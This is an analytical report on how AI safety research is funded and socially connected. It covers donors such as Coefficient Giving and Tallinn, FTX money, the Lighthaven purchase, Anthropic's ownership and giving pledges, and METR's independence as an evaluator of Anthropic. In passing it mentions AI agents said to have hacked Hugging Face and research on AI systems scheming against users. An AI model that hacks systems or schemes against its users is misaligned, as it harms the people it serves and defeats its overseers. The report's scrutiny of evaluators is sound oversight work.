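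This qualifies the picture of separation but does not refute it. Roytburg and Miller had also found that papers were less divided than people, with homophily of 71.2% when they linked papers that shared an author. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the recent similarity may come partly from researchers using AI to write, which makes their prose more alike. They did not study the communities as social groups, which they say would take anthropological or sociological research.

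AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection, with additions from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, charities such as MIRI and Redwood Research, and university groups. This was a sensible way to find safety research, and it shows that some of the companies that safety researchers worry about are also among their main employers.

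### Careers, boards and marriages

No one seems to have systematically counted the people who move between funders, charities and frontier labs, or who sit on more than one of their boards. Gleiberman used archived web pages to follow staff from one organisation to another, and mentions several cases. For example, Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI and then joined Open Philanthropy, and Vollmer helped to manage money at three EA grantmakers before running a fellowship programme.

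Transformer gives a denser example from late 2025, the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it had hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It started as a project at the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Christiano had since become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

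One family and a handful of employers thus connected a lab, an evaluator, a government agency and the field's largest funder. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith. According to the article, academics marry each other so often that universities have a name for the problem of finding two jobs in one place. A journalist chose METR as an example because it was striking, so we can't infer from it how common such ties are. American charities name their directors in public tax filings, and many researchers post their employment history online, so someone could count these ties and compare them with those in another small technical field, such as nuclear safety.

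Insiders give practical reasons for staying close. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently picked a new team, said it was much easier to take on people he knew than to vet strangers from the internet. For nearly a decade the field also had few other people to draw on, and its isolation was partly involuntary. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe", and federal agencies still had little interest in funding it. Researchers who lack support from universities and governments will turn to the remaining donors.

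If a close research community shares a mistake, nobody outside it may notice. In 2025 a group of researchers examined claims that AI systems "scheme" against their users, and warned of groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers. Money can also steer a close community towards particular topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided", and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested more mundane reasons for the field's popularity, including free pizza, students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

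Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, disclosed that connection in an article about how close-knit the funder's circle is. The article's criticism is fairly gentle, but it is a small counterexample to the idea that grantees never write about such things.

### Insular and rich are different things

Insularity and dependence on wealth don't always go together. A large computer science department may hire from all over the world and still take millions from Google. Some of AI safety's critics also doubt that mainstream computer science is independent of wealth. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, whose editors argued that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their introduction. If the editors are right,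 a safety researcher who left LessWrong for a conventional department might still depend on rich patrons, though different ones.

The co-authorship study does not include employers, funders or shareholdings, so its 83% figure does not measure researchers' wealth or financial ties. Roytburg and Miller have published their data, and adding each author's employer and funder would allow a more relevant test, such as whether researchers who share a funder work together more often than others who study the same topic.

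The more insular the community is, the less weight its members' agreement deserves. If a hundred researchers learned the case for extinction risk from the same three books and discuss it mainly with each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Agreement among the hundreds of professors who signed the 2023 statement on extinction is better evidence, provided that most of them formed their opinions independently of the community.

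Social closeness makes dissent harder, as sharing a house with colleagues or investors does. But it might also protect a group from pressure by a donor. A donor who wanted MIRI to stop warning about superintelligence would have to overcome 25 years of shared conviction, and any employee who gave in would have to explain it to their friends.

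## Financial records: grants, property and company shares

Large payments are usually easier to document than friendships. American charities file public tax returns, property buyers register their deeds, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose who controls them. These records show more reliably than guest lists or surveys how much the AI safety community depends on a few fortunes, but some of their gaps could conceal several billion dollars.

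### The early patrons

Peter Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute look small today. In 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations, and by 2013 his foundation had given the institute more than $1 million. He learned of DeepMind through the institute's conference. If his $2.25 million stake in the company earned the 5,000% return that Hodson reported, his profit was about $112 million, far more than he had given the institute.

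Jaan Tallinn gave and invested for the same purpose. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, because he thought AI was a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A founder who had Tallinn's money would not need to take it from someone who cared only about profit. Tallinn told Semafor that his plan had failed. The plan could work for a small company seeking one investor, but not for a company that wants all the money it can get. Anthropic now has more than 400 venture investors, according to a PitchBook count cited in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

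Sam Bankman-Fried gave away and invested money that turned out to belong largely to FTX's customers. The FTX Future Fund, his main fund for grants aimed at the long-term future, had committed about $160 million by the autumn of 2022. His companies had also paid about $500 million for shares in Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, which was about three times the fund's total commitments.

When FTX failed, its bankruptcy trustees tried to recover both sums. They could demand money back even from charities that had done nothing wrong, because an insolvent company's gifts come out of money it owes its creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million.

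The shares brought in much more, with FTX's creditors getting more than $1.3 billion from two rounds of sales in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts the FTX estate's stake at roughly 8% and the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure covers only the first round. The second raised about $450 million.

### The purchase of Lighthaven

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven, on November 4, 2022, for $16.5 million. The lender was Slimrock Investments, a company registered in Singapore, and the property records showed little beyond its name. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone has confirmed that Tallinn owns Slimrock. Tallinn's $20 million loan covered the full purchase price and about half of the building work.

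| Cost | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | $16.5 million | Tallinn's loan |
| Renovation, first part | About $3.5 million | Tallinn's loan |
| Renovation, the rest | About $3 million | Mostly the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy |
| The property next door | About $1.2 million | Lightcone, without a mortgage |

The total is about $24 million, and Tallinn's loan makes up 83% of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also distributes mainly Tallinn's money, so nearly all the funding for the campus came from two technology fortunes, his and Dustin Moskovitz's.

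Tallinn cannot take back a grant that Lightcone has already spent, but a lender can seize a building if the borrower stops paying. Lightcone's conference income therefore affects its independence as well as its budget. Habryka estimated at one point that the campus had lost about $1.5 million in running costs, which donors had to cover.

FTX's part in the purchase is less clear. According to the trustees' complaint, the FTX Foundation wired $500,000 to a title company on July 13, 2022 and another $500,000 on August 18, as a deposit on the hotel. The trustees called this an unpaid loan. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* quotes Habryka as responding, "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven."

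Both statements can be true. A buyer puts a deposit in escrow, where a neutral company holds it, to show the seller that the offer is serious. Because Tallinn's loan covered the full price, the deposit was due to be returned to FTX after the sale. But FTX filed for bankruptcy a week after the sale closed. Habryka says that everyone he knew there had left and that nobody answered when the escrow company wrote.

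The Guardian's claim that FTX money helped Lightcone buy the venue is therefore right in a limited sense. The seller apparently kept none of FTX's million dollars, but the deposit may have held the property while Lightcone arranged the loan.

Besides the deposit, FTX made 14 wire transfers totalling $2.9 million to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that Lightcone was then part of, according to Protos. In October 2022 FTX approved a further $1.5 million grant to Lightcone, but it collapsed weeks later and may not have paid it. With the deposit, these sums come to $5.4 million, slightly more than the $5 million in Protos's headline.

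This money makes it harder to tell what FTX paid for, because if one donor covers a charity's salaries, the charity can spend another donor's money on plumbing. The trustees also accused CFAR of ignoring them for months in 2023 and replying only after they went to court for documents. The accusation does not show that anyone at CFAR knew about the fraud, but it made a dispute over a recoverable deposit look worse than it needed to.

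### Adding up "nearly $3 billion"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media scholar who is highly critical of warnings that AI could cause human extinction, has tallied the movement's funding several times. In a 2023 Techdirt article, she put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars, based on EA organisations' websites and public donation databases. Fortune (2025) reported that her tally had risen to more than $1 billion, from a small circle of donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

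Her October 2026 map, "Nearly $3 Billion", totals $2.879 billion, including $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving. She left out about $868 million more because it was uncertain or overlapped with other entries.

Even so, the total is not the amount that donors have spent, because it adds past grants to transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. For example, a donor might give a grantmaking fund $10 million and expect to give another $20 million over the next five years. If the fund passes $6 million of the grant to a research institute, which gives $1 million to a university lab, the total would be $37 million, although the donor has spent only $10 million.

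| Entry | Amount recorded | New money from the donor so far |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's grant to the fund | $10 million | $10 million |
| Fund's transfer to the institute | $6 million | $0 |
| Institute's transfer to the lab | $1 million | $0 |
| Donor's projected giving | $20 million | $0 |
| Total | $37 million | $10 million |

Although every entry is accurate, the total is nearly four times what the donor has given. Removing the transfers would reduce it to $30 million, and removing the projection as well would leave the $10 million the donor has given. Excluding overlaps, as Weiss-Blatt did with some entries, corrects for the transfers but not the projection.

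Weiss-Blatt's figure of $2.034 billion can be roughly checked against Coefficient Giving's own total. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community. Weiss-Blatt's figure would be about a quarter of that, which is plausible and fits Zachary Robinson's account of the movement's spending. The exact share depends on judgements about how to classify grants that serve several causes, such as a grant for an EA conference with talks on both malaria and AI.

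Weiss-Blatt's count rose from more than $1 billion to $2.879 billion in less than a year, which probably overstates the growth in giving. Coefficient Giving has averaged about $670 million a year across all its causes, so new AI grants probably explain only part of the increase. The later counts probably also include more kinds of organisation and more kinds of entry.

*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group. The group counts $5.9 billion in spending and another $37.8 billion in public pledges by a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving. The spending figure is about twice Weiss-Blatt's total and about three quarters of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes, so it may well include grants unrelated to AI, such as those for mosquito nets.

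The Bull Moose Project also counted more than $611 million in political donations, almost all of it on the Democratic side. Moskovitz gave millions to defeat Donald Trump in 2016, when few politicians had an opinion about AI. A total that counts all of a donor's political giving as spending on AI reflects the donors' wealth and support for Democrats.

Although large for a research field, these sums are small compared with those in the AI industry. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, about 28 times Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole AI safety movement.

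### Looking for a second funder

Coefficient Giving's dominance matters more to a small charity than the size of the total does. Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. It is 1 if a single donor gives everything and close to 0 if thousands of donors give equal amounts. Coefficient Giving's share of Weiss-Blatt's total is 71%, and that share alone contributes

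0.71² ≈ 0.50

The other donors can add at most 0.09, even if one person gave the entire remaining 29%, so the index is between 0.50 and 0.59. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

The field is highly concentrated even if the $868 million that Weiss-Blatt left out is included. If all of that money were real and came from other donors, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54% and its contribution to the index to 0.29. If it all came from Coefficient Giving, its share would rise to 77% and its contribution to 0.60.

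AI safety charities depend more on a single donor than an index of 0.50 suggests. Two equal donors would produce the same index, but a charity that lost one of them could apply to another just as rich. A charity that Coefficient Giving turns down must compete for the remaining 29% with all the others it has turned down, and with charities it already supports that want a second donor.

One charity can reduce its dependence on a large donor by winning over other donors, but the whole field can do so without losing funding only if new donors arrive. Suppose donors give $100 in total, $71 of it from Coefficient Giving, and every charity refuses to take more than half its budget from one donor. Each dollar from Coefficient Giving would then need a matching dollar from someone else. The other donors have only $29, so Coefficient Giving could give only $29 too, and the field's total funding would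 fall from $100 to $58.

For about a year, FTX looked like the new donor. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They have had less choice in AI safety. Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

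Some charities have several backers. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. These sources are not fully independent, because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, provided the $55 million that launched the Center in 2019. Schmidt Sciences is the clearest case of outside money, though its funding also comes from a technology fortune, that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

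New funds can also draw on much the same fortunes as existing ones. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which plans to make grants four times a year and make applying easier. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. Applicants do get new judges, which is valuable if the old ones had misjudged them.

### A declared conflict of interest

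In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant came with a seat on its board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its note on the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

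This was a serious conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy handled it more openly than most donors would have. Readers of its disclosure note could discount its praise of OpenAI, but they could not tell whether it would have made the same grant to strangers. To show that, someone outside the household would have had to make the decision and publish the reasons.

Open Philanthropy also wrote in the note that it expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money itself. If the purpose of the grant was to influence the lab, the close personal ties could have seemed like an advantage to the grantmakers, because a donor who lives with the researchers will hear about problems early. But the same closeness makes it harder for the donor to judge the researchers impartially or to end the partnership.

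Those ties later extended to Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with five others after leaving OpenAI. Daniela Amodei, who had married Karnofsky, is now its president and the chair of its board, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. In at least two couples, including Christiano and his spouse, one partner has held a senior post at the field's largest funder and the other has worked at a lab or at the government body that tests the labs' models.

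Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The $30 million to OpenAI was a gift, so it brought no shares in the company that OpenAI became. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic when the Amodeis started it.

### Who owns Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The size of each man's investment is not public, and Anthropic's stock market listing did not require either man to disclose it. An American company that sells shares to the public must name its directors, its top executives, anyone who sells shares in the offering and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. With Anthropic worth about $1.1 trillion, an early investor could hold shares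 worth tens of billions of dollars without being named.

| Holder | Approximate value, late November 2026 | Who controls the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | $316 billion | The two companies |
| The seven founders | $142 billion | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake | $10 billion (estimate) | A nonprofit they have not named |
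| Tallinn | Not public | Tallinn |

The first two values are from Quiroz-Gutierrez and the third is from Canelakes. The fourth is derived from a claim by Bass (2026), a critic who posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass wrote that Moskovitz's stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

The company's valuation provides a check. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026. A stake that grew in line with the company would have gone from $500 million to

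$500 million × (965 / 61.5) ≈ $7.8 billion

So Bass's figure would be about right if nobody else had received new shares, but others did. Augment lists a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation and the $65 billion round at $965 billion. New investors got 7.9% of the company in the first and 6.7% in the second, which together reduced every earlier holder's share by about 14%. After that reduction, the stake would have been worth about $6.7 billion in May.

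The share price has risen since then. The founders' stock was worth about $99 billion at the last private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the closing price on November 23, it would have been worth about $148 billion, or 49% more. The same increase would bring the Moskovitz stake to about $10 billion if nobody has sold any of it, which is still less than 1% of the company.

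Bass also wrote that the shares are in the Good Ventures Foundation and make up most of its portfolio. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna has said only that they moved the stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. American private foundations list their investments in their annual tax returns, so Good Ventures' 2025 return would show whether Bass is right.

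Bass concluded from these facts that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". This misdescribes who pays whom. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so a nonprofit that owns its shares gets no cash from the company and has to sell them to other investors to raise any.

The weaker version of his argument is sound. A foundation that holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares can make bigger grants when the price rises, so the charities it supports have a financial reason to hope that it does. The couple's decision to give up their personal profit does not change this. The nonprofit's secrecy also compares badly with Open Philanthropy's 2017 note, which disclosed who lived with whom in connection with a $30 million grant. The stake is now worth more than 300 times that grant, and the public does not know which nonprofit owns it.

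Owning shares in Anthropic is different from controlling the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders together control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

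Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn has comparable power. Moskovitz was once a board observer, a role that let him attend meetings but not vote. The trust has had closer links to effective altruism than the shareholders, since the first trustees Anthropic named, in 2023, included Christiano and Robinson.

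The claim that effective altruists own Anthropic therefore depends on whether its founders count as effective altruists. Without them, the known EA stake is tiny next to Amazon's and Google's. If the founders do count, the movement's members control the company, and the biggest stakes connected with Coefficient Giving belong to people who married its staff. Daniela Amodei's shares alone are worth about $20 billion, twice the value of the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up.

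Tallinn's case shows that ownership is a poor guide to what someone will say. He remains an investor, yet he told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

### Gifts that depend on the share price

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon replace Moskovitz as the movement's most important donors. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion in October at the last private price, and the same shares were worth $112 billion in November at the offering price. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.3 billion to the pledge's value.

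In the filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will get the money or when. The $112 billion should not be counted as funding for the movement, because the founders can withdraw the pledges, the share price changes daily, and the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. The founders have so far sold only a small part of their holdings. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for about $280 million.

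The employees' gifts are closer to being made. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share given by longer-serving employees and one for every share given by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly 65% of the pledged stock must belong to employees who get the three-to-one match. Most of them joined when Anthropic was smaller and probably closer to the communities it came from.

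Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83, so the next addition would come at about $124.50 a share. A charity hoping for the fund's support would benefit twice from a rising price, because the fund would own more shares and each would be worth more.

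Berger told Semafor in September that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had listed their shares. The projection covers all causes, and Anthropic's first gifts after the listing plans became public included donations to a food bank and a toy programme. Stan concluded from Berger's forecast that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates how much past funding depended on those valuations, because Coefficient Giving directed most of its $8 billion while Anthropic was privately held, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. The worry is reasonable for the next few years, when much of the new money will come from people who work for the companies under scrutiny.

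Most of Anthropic's shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days after the offering to sell, and many employees cannot give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. An AI safety charity that published damaging evidence about Anthropic in February could shrink the gifts it hoped to receive in May.

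## Cases that test whether money and friendships shape public positions

Financial records can show that a charity has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, but not whether it does. The best evidence of that comes from cases where people with something to lose had to decide what to say.

### Four ways a tie could matter

Mara Holt, the invented ferry owner who funds a charity that reports on ferry accidents, could affect what the public hears about her boats in four ways. She might pick the charity because it already praises her, which is selection. The charity might choose topics that suit her, publishing accurate reports on life jackets and harbour lights but never looking at her engines. Its director might find a crack in a hull and leave it out of the report, which is self-censorship. Or he might spend so many evenings with Holt's captains that he sincerely comes to believe they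 are too careful to need an inspector, and friendship could have that effect even without a grant.

| Route | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Grantees agreed with the donor before the first grant | Grantees moved towards the donor's view after the grant |
| Choice of topics | Funded groups do accurate work but avoid questions that could cost the donor money | Funded groups take up those questions as often as other groups do |
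| Self-censorship | People are harsher in private, under pseudonyms or after they leave | People criticise a patron openly while they still have something to lose |
| Beliefs shared among friends | Views shift after someone joins a circle, and private and public opinions match | People with no friends in the circle reach the same view |

Private remarks are the best way to tell self-censorship from shared belief. Someone who hides a safety concern to protect funding or a friendship might admit it to a spouse, while someone who has come to trust the AI developers would say in private, too, that their systems are safe.

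The choice of topics is harder to study because researchers can't examine reports that a charity never wrote. Dan Hendrycks, for example, has complained that Anthropic's leaders and friendly grantmakers made interpretability research fashionable. Testing that claim would require comparing the topics of funded researchers with those of equally qualified people who had other sources of money.

### A paper that some colleagues tried to stop

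A dispute over an academic paper produced one of the most detailed accounts of self-censorship in these communities. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existential risk researchers lacked sound methods and might be increasing the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they thought rested on the moral views of a small and unrepresentative group. Effective altruists were among the main funders of existential risk research.

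More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and the published text was the 28th version. Carla Zoe Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Luke Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. These scholars privately told the pair that criticising central figures in EA could cost a researcher funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people privately thanked the pair for writing what they would not dare to write themselves, and some asked to keep their agreement secret.

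Self-censorship would produce this gap between private agreement and public silence. However, the account comes from one side and does not name the people it describes, and Cremer wrote that she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Even so, a researcher who wrongly expects to lose a grant will keep just as quiet as one who is right, and the donor may never hear about it.

Cremer also reported that reviewers who identified strongly with EA reacted worst. This is weaker evidence, because people who hold a view will dislike a paper attacking it even if nobody pays them.

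William MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear of their experience, and he invited people who wanted to write deep criticism of EA or longtermism to ask him for funding. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* disputes the value of such invitations, arguing that few deep critiques win funding, that grantmakers share similar backgrounds and opinions, and that some critics face soft censorship from their superiors. Rejected applications would be more informative than a list of successful grants, which cannot settle the dispute because critics may rarely apply or may send in weak proposals.

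The dispute was about the theory of existential risk, not any AI company's conduct. Still, it shows that worry about a funder's reaction was a factor in decisions about publication, and that two researchers could publish anyway under their own names.

### Predictions for the next five years

In early 2026 a writer on the EA Forum described how Anthropic's money could weaken the company's critics without anyone intending it. People who worried about AI joined Anthropic, its success made them rich, and their gifts would soon support charities that are supposed to oversee it. The writer compared this to Moloch, Scott Alexander's name for a system whose members produce an outcome that none of them chose.

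Under this theory, employees would give to work they liked, such as evaluations that fit Anthropic's own safety policy, and groups that wanted the company to stop would get little. The writer thought a charity was captured once it could no longer publish findings that threatened its donors, even if it had no such findings. An institute that tests a drug company's products has the same problem if the company pays for it, even when the drugs work.

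If the theory is right, the writer expects money from Anthropic shares to make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety charities within five years. Funding for groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The writer would admit being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the field's funding and charities' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

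These predictions could turn out to be false, which makes them more useful than most accusations about the movement's money. But they mainly test selection, meaning which groups get funded, rather than whether money changes what a group says. A group that calls for a pause in 2026 and still calls for one in 2031, on a smaller budget, hasn't changed its mind or stopped saying so. METR's budget could also grow slowly because it refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs.

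The thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and non-industry sources supplied 55%, the first prediction would be correct, but half of the writer's test for being wrong would also be met. The other half depends heavily on Congress, which might pass a strict law regardless of what the charities wrote, or ignore their work even if it was excellent.

To test whether gifts influence charities, researchers would need to record what each charity says about Anthropic now, before most employees can give away their shares. They could then compare that record with what the same charity says after receiving a large gift, and with what charities that received nothing say.

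### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

METR is the most important case because Anthropic has given it an official role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's criteria, independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

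A month earlier, Bass had charged that METR did depend on it, because Good Ventures' Anthropic shares support the organisations that fund METR.

METR describes its funding differently. It says it has accepted no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (part of the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy, whose original donors METR does not name.

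The list does contain links to Anthropic's shareholders, though Bass emphasised a different link. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, still owns Anthropic shares. Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares.

How much this matters depends on how much each donor gives. Suppose that a donor supplies a fifth of an evaluator's budget and keeps half of his wealth in Anthropic stock. If the share price halves and he cuts his giving in proportion to his wealth, the evaluator loses

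0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

of its budget. That would be unwelcome but not fatal. If the same donor supplied the whole budget, the loss would be 25%. METR's list has no amounts, so a reader cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR is therefore turning down the fastest-growing source of money in its field, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is on Anthropic's payroll.

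Free access to models may create more dependence than donations do. AI companies give METR large amounts of free model usage, and METR needs their permission to see anything confidential. An evaluator can replace a donor who leaves, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's confidential information.

### Friends among the evaluators

Critics who focus on social ties rather than money have a better argument. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

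Holden Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR discloses in *Holden Karnofsky* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The disclosure is direct, but readers still have to decide how much to discount METR's work because of these ties.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman responds to the forum's standard for independent evaluation with a hypothetical case about a family. A brother gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who works there, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, she offers him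 a job at four times his salary.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the story to introduce a list of gaps in the standard. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that no rule of this kind can stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back.

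These are good reasons to write a stricter standard, but they are weaker evidence that any particular evaluation was biased. Showing bias would require comparing the evaluator's report with what the evaluator saw.

### What METR published about Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, and in November an unusually direct comparison of the two versions became possible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

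METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

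METR told the public that a company it depends on for access had not been fully frank. That is evidence against self-censorship, but it is a poor test of Bass's theory about the share price, because METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading and investors like to hear that a company's research is speeding up. Bass also argues that alarm about AI helps Anthropic, so both favorable and alarming reports could fit his theory. A better test would be a finding that cost Anthropic money, such as one that it should delay a profitable model.

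The terms under which METR publishes a review matter as much as its willingness to criticize. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that the reviewers had not changed any conclusion.

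That is reassuring about one review but less so about a series. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company vetoes three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, only two of them critical. The evaluator can still truthfully say in each one that the company cut nothing from it.

The November terms were better in one respect, because METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though they must take METR's word for what the missing evidence implies.

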